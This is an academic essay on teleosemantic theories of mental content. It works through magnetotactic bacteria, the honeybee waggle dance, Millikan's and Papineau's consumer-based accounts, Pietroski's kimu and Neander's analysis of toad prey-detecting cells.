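The magnetotactic species that biologists know best, a freshwater bacterium called *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*, senses chemicals as well as magnetic fields. Philosophers often miss this and treat the magnetosomes as the bacterium's only source of information. De Sá Pereira, for example, calls them its only sensory faculty. Herz, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *A Two‐Protein Chemoreceptor Complex Regulates Oxygen Thresholds in Bacterial Magneto‐Aerotaxis*, counted 55 genes in this species for chemoreceptors, the proteins with which a cell detects chemical conditions. They deleted some of these genes and watched where the bacteria gathered in a thin glass tube, with the magnetic field cancelled out. Normal cells gathered about 3 millimetres from the air, while cells lacking one two-protein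 receptor gathered only about 1.8 millimetres from it. The receptor evidently helps to drive the cells away from oxygen, even without a magnetic field.

The cells gather where there is a little oxygen, at 2 to 4 micromoles per litre compared with 216 at the surface, rather than avoiding it entirely. Weigel and Pfeiffer also describe earlier experiments in which cells in oxygen-free surroundings swam along the field in the opposite direction from usual, and turned round as soon as they met oxygen. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes similar behaviour in other magnetotactic bacteria, which swim down while oxygen is above an upper threshold and keep going until it falls below a lower one.

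Weigel and Pfeiffer tested magnetic bacteria in fields that pointed the wrong way. They grew cultures for at least ten generations in an artificial field that imitated one hemisphere or the other, which gave them populations of mostly north-seeking or mostly south-seeking cells. They then put these populations into glass tubes with air at one end and measured how densely the cells gathered in the low-oxygen band. The peak density was 70 to 75% lower when the field was wrong for the population. Mutants without magnetosomes gathered equally well whichever way the field pointed, about as well as magnetic cells in the right field and clearly better than magnetic cells in the wrong one.

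Part of Dretske's account holds up, since a reversed field keeps most of the cells out of the water that suits them even though their oxygen receptors are working. But "less oxygen this way" now seems a poor description of what the magnetosomes indicate, because the same alignment serves a cell that has too much oxygen and swims down and a cell that has too little and swims up. Both succeed because the magnetosomes lie along a line that leads up and down, with the same end always pointing down. "Down is this way" is a better candidate, with the oxygen receptors determining which way the cell swims. Dretske's puzzle remains, because the magnetosomes could instead indicate "local magnetic north", and the bar magnet causes an error only if they indicate "down".

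The oxygen receptors detect how much oxygen there is where the cell is, while the magnetosomes supply a direction. Because the two are parts of one method rather than rival ways of detecting one thing, the receptors are not the second route that Dretske imagined. The oxygen sense also has its own distal content problem. The two-protein receptor works through a molecule involved in the cell's energy metabolism, and Herz and colleagues found signs that it also helps the cell respond to nitrate, which the bacteria can use in place of oxygen. It is therefore unclear whether the receptor's activity means that there is too much oxygen outside or something about the state of the cell's own metabolism.

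### Errors that the animal can find for itself

A cell with oxygen receptors can at least register that it has gone the wrong way. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) bases content on a much more sophisticated ability to detect one's own errors.

Buckner starts from a dilemma for Dretske about how closely a state must be linked to its content during learning. If the link must be perfect, the content is definite, but an animal could make mistakes only after leaving the setting in which it learned. Real learners make mistakes from the beginning and can go on improving for decades. If the link can be looser, mistakes during learning are possible, but a bird's state may be loosely linked to houseflies, flies, prey and dark specks all together. Reward goes with each of these to some degree, so the history of rewards doesn't determine which one the state represents.

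Buckner thinks the way out is to look at what learning is changing a state to indicate. Some animals predict what they are about to perceive and adjust when the prediction is wrong. A monkey, for example, might have a state that occurs in response to anything round and red and leads it to expect something sweet. After biting into a wax apple, the monkey begins to take account of smell and weight as well, and the state comes to track apples more closely. On Buckner's definition, the content of such a state is whatever property the state is systematically likely to indicate better if error-correcting learning in that environment changes it at all. The monkey's state therefore already meant "apple" when the monkey bit the wax, because learning was likely to make it a better indicator of apples.

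Buckner works this out for a model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a neural network that learns to predict its next input. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it has to treat patterns alike when they predict the same things. It also learns from its errors to separate patterns that predict different things. Over time it tends to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together. For simple animals these clusters will mostly be natural kinds, much as in Martínez's account of the peach-eater, though Buckner identifies them through the animal's learning.

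One attraction of this theory is that a mistake has effects inside the animal that experimenters can look for. Buckner hopes this will help with disputes such as one about chimpanzees. A subordinate chimpanzee tends to take food that a dominant rival cannot see. Some researchers conclude that it represents what the rival sees, and others that it represents only the rival's line of gaze. They agree about the data but have disagreed for two decades about how to interpret them. Under Buckner's definition, the answer depends on which of the two the chimpanzee would come to track more closely after its predictions failed.

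The theory still depends partly on the past, since its definition requires properly functioning error correction, and something has to determine what proper functioning is. It also has difficulty with mistakes that an animal never discovers. A predator that avoids everything resembling a honeybee will not find out that droneflies are harmless. Buckner can say that the predator's state would come to track bees if it changed, but if nothing ever causes it to change, there may be no fact about how it would change.

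Buckner allows that natural selection and simple conditioning may produce more basic kinds of content, on which the forward-looking kind builds. The bacterium could have only the most basic kind. Weigel and Pfeiffer's cultures adapted to the field they grew in, but over generations. Biologists don't yet know how much of this adaptation comes from changes within single cells and how much from changes in which cells survive, but neither would be much like predicting something and learning when the prediction fails.

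### Whether the bacterium represents anything

Tyler Burge thinks it is a mistake to look for content in the bacterium at all. A biologist can explain what the cell does by describing how it responds to magnetic forces and how this response helped its ancestors reach water with less oxygen. Adding that the cell's state is accurate or inaccurate, Burge wrote in 2010, "yields no empirical illumination", so there is no reason to call the state a representation. It does count as one under teleosemantic theories, which Burge takes as a sign that these theories miss what is distinctive about representation.

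In *Liberal Representationalism* (2016), Artiga replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. If teleosemantics is true, being a representation just consists in standing between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. An explanation that mentions those functions cannot make representation superfluous, any more than an explanation in terms of H₂O shows that water was not involved. This is a good answer to the claim that one explanation excludes the other, but it doesn't show that anyone gains much by applying the concept to bacteria. In his reply, *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), Schulte separates the exclusion argument from what he regards as the real explanatory challenge.

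Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* comes closer to showing that treating detectors as representations is useful. Crickets have a pair of nerve cells that fire at the ultrasound of hunting bats and make the cricket steer away. Researchers assumed that the firing carried a message about bats, asked which feature of the firing carried it, and found that bursts predict the cricket's turns while isolated spikes don't. Artiga argues that many such detectors are representations in the full sense, and he includes magnetosomes among his examples. But the cricket is a much better example than the bacterium, because its nerve cells have something like a code for researchers to work out. It is hard to think of a similar discovery that depended on treating the magnetosomes' alignment as a message.

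Other philosophers accept that Burge has a point about bacteria and try to tighten teleosemantics. *Perceptual representations* (Schulte 2015) defends a teleosemantic account that requires perceptual constancy, the ability to track one feature of the world through large changes in stimulation. A tiger stalking a deer, for example, tracks the deer's size at different distances. Artiga traces the reasoning behind this kind of requirement to Kim Sterelny. Some ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile in response to chemical cues. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, the workers threw out 90% of them. The piping plover, a shorebird that distracts predators from its nest, adjusts its display to the intruder's distance and line of approach. An explanation that still holds when circumstances differ slightly has to mention the chemical for the ants but the danger for the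 plover, because the same danger could have reached the plover's senses in many ways.

The magnetosomes clearly belong in the same category as the ants. It is less clear whether constancy also solves the distal content problem, as Schulte hopes in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018). Garson objects in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that a core part of the solution is just a more restrictive version of Dretske's from 1986. And a critic could still say that the content of an innate constancy mechanism is the disjunction of the light patterns it responds to, because that set is fixed, however large.

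Patrick Butlin instead places the requirement on the consumer, the system that uses the representation. He allows that a very simple sensor can produce a representation, provided that its consumer is capable of independent action. Magnetosomes do badly on this test too. The magnetic field turns them and the cell together, as wind turns a weathervane, so nothing in the cell has to respond to their direction. Other researchers had suggested that a receptor in a related species actively senses the field, but Herz and colleagues found no support for such a role in any of the receptors they tested.

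Nicholas Shea is more liberal, and according to Artiga he accepts that some plant processes and some hormones probably represent things. But he requires that a system produce its outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and he doubts that most detectors do this. Artiga replies that a less robust system will succeed less often, but that content can still explain its successes. The oxygen experiments suggest that the bacterium may come closer to meeting Shea's requirement than philosophers would expect. *Magnetospirillum* reaches its preferred water from above or below, and mutants reach it without a compass. But the oxygen receptors make this outcome robust, so they are better candidates for representing something than the magnetosomes are.

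None of these refinements would satisfy Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" things. On their view, a simple creature can be directed at something, and can miss it, although none of its states is true or false. They accept that natural selection explains this directedness, but deny that correlation and function together are enough to make a state true or false. They think truth and falsity depend on social practices.

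In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) reply that Millikan's theory doesn't build content out of correlations. A correlation holds across many cases, like the one between the number of rings in trees and their age, whereas content concerns whether a particular signal matches the condition that its receiver needs it to match. If a car's light sensor signals darkness at noon, the headlights come on when they aren't needed, and the mismatch between the signal and the light explains why. Hutto and Myin accept that signals can fail in this way. For Mann and Pain, a signal is false if it doesn't match the condition it has the function of matching.

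Hutto and Myin also require a representation to present its object in a particular way. Thoughts of the morning star and thoughts of the evening star, for example, present Venus differently. Following Fodor, they argue that selection can't supply this. Mann and Pain answer that Millikan's theory doesn't have to supply ways of presenting an object, because she explains such pairs of thoughts without them.

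Mann and Pain seem to have the stronger argument about truth, because it is hard to see what more Hutto and Myin could require of a signal that no one utters. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a blog post critical of Hutto and Myin, suggests that the dispute eventually becomes merely verbal, and offers them the word "schmepresentations" for what cognitive scientists study. But Mann and Pain's reply requires a receiver that responds to the signal, and the bacterium may not have one, because the magnetic field turns the whole cell.

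## The honeybee's dance and the use of signals

When a honeybee forager finds good food more than about 100 metres away, she returns to the hive and dances on the comb. Other workers follow her movements and then fly out to look for the food. The dance clearly has receivers, whereas a magnetic bacterium may have nothing inside it that responds to its compass. Ruth Millikan uses the dance as one of her main examples of how a signal gets its content from the way its receivers use it.

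### Reading a dance

The dancer runs in a straight line while waggling her body, loops back to the start and repeats the run. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* explains that the angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the point on the horizon below the sun. The duration of the run gives the distance to the food. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* describes the relation between distance and duration as roughly linear from under 100 metres to over a kilometre, though the slope varies between environments.

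By a common rule of thumb, each second of waggling stands for about a kilometre of distance to the food. Straight up stands for the direction of the sun. If a bee waggles for 1.5 seconds at 60° to the right of straight up while the sun is due south, the food is about 1.5 kilometres away and 60° clockwise from south, on a bearing of 240°. Once the sun has moved 30° further west, a dance for the same food must point 30° to the right of straight up.

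Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, tested whether bees can follow these directions without help from landmarks. They trained foragers in Berlin to fly 12.4 metres to a feeder at the end of a tunnel. A black-and-white pattern on the walls made the distance seem like several hundred metres, because bees judge how far they have flown by how much of the scene passes their eyes. The experimenters then caught bees leaving the hive and put them into another tunnel, 2 metres long, that in most trials pointed to one side of the food. Some of these bees were recruits that had just followed a dance and were trying to reach the feeder for the first time. The tunnel forced the bees up to 30° off course, and a camera recorded which way they turned when they came out.

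The bees began to correct their course almost at once. The recruits' bearings centred on the direction of the food but scattered widely around it, with some more than 90° off. An earlier study had found recruits arriving within 15° of the feeder, probably because they could also use scents and landmarks.

*Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* reports an experiment on whether bees that follow a dance learn only a direction and distance to fly, or also where the food is. Bees followed dances for food 388 metres from the hive, and the researchers then released them at five other places. A bee that had learned only the direction and distance would fly that route from its release point and end up in the wrong place. The bees did fly as the dance indicated, but they then searched towards the real location of the food. From several hundred flights, the researchers concluded that a follower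 also works out where the danced route would have ended and uses its memory of the landscape to get there.

Bees are born able to dance, though not well. Workers isolated from the colony as soon as they emerge as adults can still signal where food is, but their dances are more disordered and their angles less accurate. *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* compared dances before an audience of only adult workers with dances before an equally large audience in which 41% were very young bees, which don't follow dances. The dancers' angles varied more when fewer bees could follow.

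### Millikan's theory

Millikan's theory begins with a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has shaped to cooperate. In the honeybee's dance, both are whole animals, the dancer and the follower. The dancer must dance correctly for the follower to gain anything by flying 1.5 kilometres, and the dance helps the colony only if another bee acts on it.

A bee may perform a dance with a combination of angle and duration that no bee has used before. Selection can't have favoured that dance for its past effects, because it has none. As Artiga explains in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, selection instead favoured a mechanism for producing a family of dances that correspond to a range of places.

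A mapping rule connects each signal in the family with a condition in the world. For the bees, the rule takes a run's angle and duration, along with the time and place of the dance, and gives a location with nectar. A change in the dance corresponds to a change in the condition, so a longer run goes with more distant nectar. Other parts of the content stay fixed. For example, the dance is about nectar whatever the angle of the run.

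The movements alone don't determine which rule is the right one. *East Learns from West* discusses a mixed colony of Asian and European honeybees. The Asian bees make longer waggle runs, so a run of a given length can stand for different distances in the two species. The Asian bees in the colony could still find food by following European dances, perhaps because they had learned the other code. On Millikan's theory, the dances can still have definite contents, because learning as well as evolution can fit a consumer to a producer.

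To find the right rule, Millikan looks at past occasions when consumers' responses helped keep consumers of that kind in existence, and asks which correspondence between signals and the world explains those successes. She calls the conditions in this explanation "Normal" conditions. Bees that followed dances fed their colonies by flying to places with nectar, so a dance means that there is nectar at the place its angle and duration indicate.

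Normal conditions don't have to be usual. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, mentions the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart after anything that might be a passing female. They chase pebbles, distant birds, tiny midges and, very occasionally, a female. The behavior has persisted because of those few females.

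The directions in a honeybee's dance don't always benefit the colony. *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing* reports that colonies whose dances lacked information about direction recruited fewer bees to syrup feeders. When colonies gathered food from natural sources, however, the information sometimes increased the harvest and sometimes made no difference. This is compatible with Millikan's theory, which relies only on the occasions when the information helped.

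The scatter in the Berlin experiment raises the harder question of how precise a dance's content can be. If followers have always used a dance to reach a general area and then relied on scent, their success depended on nectar being somewhere in that area, not at an exact point. The dance's content may then be only as precise as the followers' flights, even though an observer can measure the angle of the run to the degree.

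### A signal that is mostly false

Beavers slap their tails on the water when something alarms them, and other beavers dive for cover. These splashes form a very simple family of signals that differ only in time and place. Diving in response helped the ancestors of today's beavers when danger was nearby and otherwise wasted energy. Diving therefore succeeded because splashes corresponded to danger in time and place, which is why a splash means "danger here now".

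A beaver's tail splash means danger even if nearly every splash is a false alarm. Suppose that diving reduces a beaver's fitness by one unit, while staying on the surface during real danger reduces it by 1,000. Diving at every splash is then better on average than ignoring them all, as long as more than one splash in 1,000 is genuine. False alarms, like the frog's pellets, contribute nothing to that benefit, so they are not part of the signal's content.

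Real beavers respond more selectively to tail slaps than the beavers in the philosophical example. According to the National Park Service's *"Leave it to Beavers" Narrative*, the whole family pays attention when the adult female slaps her tail, but hardly any of them respond when a young beaver does. A young beaver's splash presumably still means danger even though other beavers no longer trust it, since the mechanism that produces it exists because earlier splashes sent beavers diving.

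Millikan's theory allows a signal to be false nearly all the time, but it doesn't allow a useful signal to have always been false. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, argues that this is a defect. If the condition a signal once matched disappears, but the signal stays useful because it now matches something else, selection will gradually give it the new content and make it true again. Mendelovici's main example is colour. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, our experience of colour is always false, yet useful and stable across generations. Artiga agrees that teleosemantics can't allow this combination, but doesn't regard that as a problem. It hardly is one for splashes and dances, but it seems odd for a theory of content to rule out a view about colours before anyone has investigated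 them.

### Signals that describe and direct

Millikan distinguishes directive representations, which work like a shopping list, from descriptive ones, which work like an inventory. The two lists can contain the same words, but a shopper changes what is in the bag to match a shopping list and corrects an inventory to match what is in the bag. Millikan thinks most simple animal signals are both directive and descriptive, and she calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

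Millikan's simplest case is a hen calling her chicks to food. The call exists because it brings chicks to the food, so it has the directive content "come here now and eat". It can do this in the Normal way only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has the descriptive content "here's food now". The chick comes when it hears the call, without first forming a belief about food, consulting its desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

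For this reason, Millikan treats such a signal as more primitive than a description joined to an instruction. An animal can use purely descriptive states only if it has some way of combining them with its goals. She knew of evidence that a bee following the dance marks the location on an inner map. But she argued that if the bee only uses the mark to fly there for nectar, then the mark, like the dance, both describes and directs.

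The release experiment suggests that the follower's state is more flexible than the chick's, because bees from different starting points need different routes to the same place. Ward (2026) holds that a directive state is a representation only if it helps a system reach an outcome in varying conditions and isn't tied to any one behaviour. The displaced followers seem to have a state that meets both conditions. Ward expects few states to qualify. A frog's instruction to snap at the spot where something has just moved looks like a poor candidate, because it can produce only that behaviour.

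Artiga raises another challenge in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. He argues that if simple representations are both descriptive and directive, the central claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. That would undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the pushmi-pullyu category. The derivations of "nectar over there" and "danger here now" don't depend on this dispute, however, because they use only the descriptive side.

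### Deriving "frog food"

The same steps apply to the frog, with its visual system as the producer and its prey-catching mechanisms as the consumer. For simplicity, suppose the signals in the family differ only in when they occur and where they direct the tongue. The consumer's function is to feed the frog, because feeding frogs kept such mechanisms in existence.

On Millikan's account, the frog's signal means "frog food here now", because food at the indicated place is what all the successful tongue strikes had in common. The signal doesn't mean "small, dark, moving thing", because such a thing was useful only if it was edible, and it doesn't mean "fly", because a worm also fed the frog. A pattern of light on the retina doesn't feed a frog, so Millikan has an answer to the distal content problem that doesn't require learning.

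This differs from Millikan's earlier description. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, points out that she gave the content as the presence of an edible bug in 1990 and as frog food in 1991. He thinks the reasoning behind the change also applies to a call that marmosets give when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Biologists take the call to mean that there are insects to eat. Insects are an important source of protein for marmosets, so if flies matter to a frog only as food, insects presumably matter to these marmosets only as protein. The call should then mean "protein here", even though marmosets can't recognise protein.

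### Papineau's version

David Papineau also explains a representation's content by its use, but he starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with. For example, a belief might lead me to go to the fridge when I am hungry. Going there will satisfy my hunger if there is food in the fridge, so the belief means that there is food in the fridge.

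Nobody acts on a single belief. I also need to believe that the fridge is in the kitchen and that I can open it. Papineau therefore applies his formula to sets of beliefs, and finds what each belief contributes by comparing the different sets it belongs to. But I may fail even if all my beliefs are true, because success also depends on things I have no beliefs about, such as gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account needs some further change, though it is unclear what.

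Desires have a chain of effects much like the one that made the frog case difficult. Hunger leads to eating, which leads to the absorption of nutrients, which leads to a longer life. Papineau selects the desire's "specific function", the most immediate effect it is supposed to have as one component of a larger system. The specific function of thirst is to get water into the body. A thirsty animal with a diseased stomach may get no benefit from drinking, but its thirst has still performed this function, and its belief that there was water in the stream was still true.

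He can also explain lucky successes. Suppose a monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. Its thirst has achieved its end, but its belief that there was water in the stream was false. The belief was supposed to contribute by matching the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it didn't contribute in that way.

Critics point to desires that could not have been selected for bringing about what is desired. A desire for sunny weather has never made the sun come out, and someone may be the first person to want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia. Papineau could reply that people build such desires out of concepts that got their contents in simpler desires. This seems the right sort of answer, but it needs an account of how individual concepts get their own contents from whole beliefs and desires.

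Frogs may have no beliefs or desires, and Papineau once doubted that such creatures' states have definite contents. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he gave a general formula for content. If a consumer has the end E and responds to a signal with behaviour B, the signal's content is the condition that ensures that B brings about E. The content of the frog's signal therefore depends on what E is. If the specific end of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog, the signal means "food". If the end is only to get a small moving thing into the stomach, the signal means "small moving thing", which can include a pellet.

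### Oxygen, infections and crows

A frog needs gravity and oxygen to catch a fly and benefit from it, and both were present every time the signal led to a meal. On the usual view, the signal still doesn't mean that either is present, because content includes only conditions specific to the signal. Gravity and oxygen are just as present when the signal is absent, so they don't explain why it was better for the frog to snap when the signal occurred than at other times.

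This reply doesn't help with conditions that vary. A frog that swallows an infected fly may die of it, and one that snaps while a crow stands nearby may be eaten. The meals that helped frogs survive were uninfected and eaten with no crow nearby. Neander argued in 1995 that Millikan's theory therefore gives the frog's signal absurdly detailed content, something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". By the same reasoning, a male hoverfly's signal would mean "fertile female that will not be eaten soon". Withrington adds that a vervet's leopard alarm would have to mean a leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed, since running from a well-fed leopard saves no lives.

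Millikan answers that a producer can have the function of matching its signals to such a condition only if it is sensitive to signs of that condition. Nothing that reaches the frog's eye indicates that a fly is free of disease, so the content of the frog's signal can't include that condition.

Whether this works depends on what sensitivity means. Suppose that 80 of every 100 signals coincide with a fly and that 5% of flies are infected. Then 76 of the 100 signals coincide with a healthy fly, far more than 100 moments chosen at random would. The signal therefore carries information that a healthy fly is present, although it can't distinguish healthy flies from infected ones. Withrington objects that Millikan requires only a correlation, and that the signal does correlate with healthy flies.

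She could also require that the producer respond differently to healthy and infected flies. But a frog's eye responds the same way to a moving fly and a moving pellet of the same size, so a requirement strict enough to remove "uninfected" might remove "food" as well. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the derivation of "frog food".

### Whether consumers need information

Shea also thinks that Millikan gives the producer too little attention, but for a different reason. People often explain an animal's success by pointing out that it acted on a true representation. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1996 that teleosemantics makes such explanations empty, and Shea developed the argument in 2007. If a signal's content is by definition the condition under which acting on it succeeds, then "it succeeded because the signal was true" amounts to "it succeeded because the condition for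 its success held". This is like saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has the power to do so. Shea thinks the problem remains even though the definition mentions only past successes, because the link between truth and success is still a matter of definition.

His remedy is to add an input condition. A signal represents a state of affairs only if it also carries information about that state of affairs, and only if having carried that information helps explain why the signalling system exists. In his sense, a signal carries information when it raises the probability that the state of affairs obtains, provided that the correlation has a common natural reason within some region. This definition doesn't mention success, so part of what makes a signal true no longer depends on the success that its truth is meant to explain.

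Millikan replied that we can explain success by truth without mentioning natural information, although we need information to explain the inputs to simple signalling systems. Artiga goes further, arguing that if the circularity is a real problem, Shea's own theory probably shares it, because that theory keeps the success condition and only adds to it.

In the bees' case, the original explanation seems less empty than the pill's, because it includes an informative fact about a place. The follower found nectar because there was nectar where the dance directed her. Only the general statement that true signals lead to success looks like a definition. But Shea has a point about repeated success. An explanation of why followers keep finding nectar day after day has to mention that dances correlate with nectar, and they correlate because of the dancer's own trip. His condition still doesn't solve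 the problem of the infected fly, because the frog's signal makes a healthy fly more likely in the sense he defines.

How one measures information also matters. Stephen Mann measures what a dance transmits by how much it raises followers' chances of finding food. This measure may suit biologists well, but it couldn't serve Shea's purpose, because it defines information in terms of success.

### The kimu

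In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that consumer-based theories can go badly wrong. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hill escape them.

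On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state B means something like "no snorf this way", because it helped the kimu's ancestors only by leading them to places without snorf. Nothing in a kimu's brain represents red on this theory, though it is natural to describe the kimu as seeing red things and wanting to see more of them. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them.

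Millikan accepts the verdict, arguing that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. A tortoise can surely think "chow this way", though it can't see that a plant is nutritious. If creatures could represent only what affects their senses, she suggests, they could never represent anything behind the surfaces of things.

Carolyn Price defends the same verdict on the grounds that we attribute contents to make sense of behaviour, and that the wish to avoid snorf is a much better reason for climbing a hill every morning than the wish to see something red. But people do climb hills for the view, and the kimu enjoy seeing red. The flag example is also difficult for Price, because a creature that wants to avoid snorf has no reason to walk into a crowd of them.

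The tortoise is a better example for Millikan, but it eats the plant, so the plant's food value eventually affects it, and a tortoise that stayed hungry might learn to look elsewhere. The absence of snorf, by contrast, never affects a kimu in any way it could notice. One can therefore agree with Millikan that animals represent more than they sense without agreeing that they represent whatever made their behaviour useful. Neander's theory, unlike Millikan's, implies that state B represents red.

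Withrington has found a real case with a similar structure. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in rolled-up leaves, which are scarce and don't last long. A bat inside a suitable leaf calls, and members of its group fly to it. Roosts protect bats from predators, so a theory based on benefit seems to imply that the call means, at least in part, "safe from predators here". Biologists who study these bats, however, describe the calls as conveying the location of a roost.

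Millikan might answer that the receiving bat's task is only to reach a roost, and that safety is a further benefit. This answer closely resembles Papineau's appeal to specific functions and gives the result the biologists want. But the most immediate task of the frog's tongue is to catch what is in front of it, and it can do that even when the object is a pellet.

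## The toad's recognition of worms

In Karen Neander's causal-informational theory, a representation's content comes from what the animal's senses respond to, not from what its behaviour achieves. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she defended the theory using the example of how toads pick out prey, which neuroscientists had studied for decades. Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues in Kassel, Germany, ran many of the experiments, using the common toad, *Bufo bufo*.

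### Worms and anti-worms

A toad that notices prey turns towards it, follows it, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. It seldom turns towards anything that lacks the features of prey, so by the time it turns it has already told prey from non-prey. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim therefore measured the number of turns per minute in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System* (1978). A black strip moved around the toad at 20° per second, 7 centimetres from its eye, against a white background. A toad that isn't interested hardly turns, while one that keeps up with the strip has to turn through 1,200° a minute, which takes 30 turns if the average turn is 40°.

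Every strip started as a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres, which spanned about 2° of the toad's visual field. The experimenters stretched it in one direction to 2, 4, 8 or 10 times that length. A strip moving lengthwise was a "worm", and the same strip moving broadside was an "anti-worm". The 20 toads preferred worms, and as the anti-worms got longer, the toads turned toward them less often. Their response to squares enlarged in both directions fell between the two. Whether a strip is a worm depends on its direction of movement as well as its shape, so a horizontal strip is a worm when it moves sideways and an anti-worm when it moves up or down.

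The team also recorded from single nerve cells in paralysed toads while similar strips passed, to find out which cells' firing changed with strip length in the same way as the toads' turning did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves for firing and turning had the same shape.

| Type of cell | Where it is | Cells recorded | Correlation with turning, anti-worms | Correlation with turning, worms |
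|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Pretectal thalamus | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six cell types had a correlation of 0.9 for worms, so only their correlations for anti-worms distinguish them. The T5(2) cells did best, but only slightly better than the R2 cells in the eye. Because a correlation doesn't measure how steep a curve is, Ewert and colleagues also took the difference between the responses to a worm and an anti-worm of the same size and divided it by their sum. If a toad turns 30 times for the worm and 10 times for the anti-worm, the result is 20/40, or 0.5. The result is 1 if there is no response to the anti-worm. They concluded that T5(2) cells are selective for worms but not specific to them, because they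 found no cell that responded to only one configuration.

Later recordings from freely moving toads make a better case for the T5(2) cells. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert reports that a cell's firing climbed when a worm entered its part of the visual field and peaked shortly before the toad turned. An anti-worm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad sat still. Occasionally a toad was inattentive, and even a worm produced only weak firing and no turn. Electrical stimulation of the tectum near these cells makes a toad turn or snap as if it had seen prey. Some of the cells send fibres to the nerve cells that work the jaw and tongue, so they are much closer in the pathway to the snap than the optic nerve fibres that Lettvin and colleagues recorded in 1959.

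### Damage, training and motivation

The T5(2) cells seem to get their selectivity from inhibition. In Ewert's model, T5(1) cells excite them, and TH3 cells, which respond to things that extend across their direction of movement, inhibit them. Ewert's group tested this by destroying the pretectal thalamus, where the TH3 cells are, while recording from a T5(2) cell on the same side. The cell then fired in very strong bursts at both worms and anti-worms, and the toad tried to catch both. Toads with this damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee from large ones. Some selectivity can return, depending on the extent of the damage.

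A young toad prefers worms as soon as it has changed from a tadpole, without any practice at catching prey. Training toads by hand-feeding makes them less selective about shape. Ewert hypothesizes that learning removes some of the inhibition, which makes them readier to catch prey, non-prey and even predator-like objects. If experimenters then inactivate a forebrain area related to the mammalian hippocampus, the old selectivity returns. Toads also stop responding to a particular dummy once they are used to it, yet may respond fully to another worm-like dummy of the same size with different markings. They evidently learn more about prey than Bergman allowed for the frog.

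Whether a toad hunts also depends on its motivation. In the mating season, toads mostly look for mates and are slow to hunt. Ewert includes feeding among the motivations that act on the tectal cells or on the motor centres they reach, which is presumably how hunger affects what a toad will chase.

Researchers have since traced similar circuits in zebrafish larvae, which hunt small moving prey. AF7, a small pretectal area, responds specifically to the most effective prey-like stimulus, and destroying it with a laser markedly reduces hunting. Pretectal damage in toads has nearly the opposite effect, so the toad's wiring diagram doesn't simply carry over to other animals. The tectum looks more alike in the two. *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit of prey* combines imaging of tectal cells with ablation and behavioural experiments, and concludes that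 the cells' selectivity and connections may suit them to detecting prey that swims across the visual field. The preference for worms over anti-worms also varies among frogs and toads, and is strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs.

### Neander's definition

Neander argues that philosophers should focus on the content of T5(2) cell activation. She thinks a theory of perceptual content should supply the contents needed by the science of perception, which tries to explain how the animal's visual system distinguishes things. Scientists explain T5(2) firing by an object's size, proportions and direction of movement. They don't need to mention its food value, because two objects that look and move alike affect the cells in the same way even if only one is edible.

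As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, Neander's definition has two clauses. A state R, produced by a perceptual system, has the content that C is present if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to causes nearer than C, this was because responding to them was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

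In Neander's sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. The first clause gives T5(2) firing the content that a small, elongated thing is moving along its longest axis at a certain place. It can't give the content "toad food", because selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no toad's eye was ever sensitive to food value as such. "Uninfected food with no crow nearby" is excluded for the same reason. Millikan had trouble excluding that content without also excluding "food", whereas Neander accepts excluding both. By the same reasoning, the content of the frog's state is "small, dark, moving".

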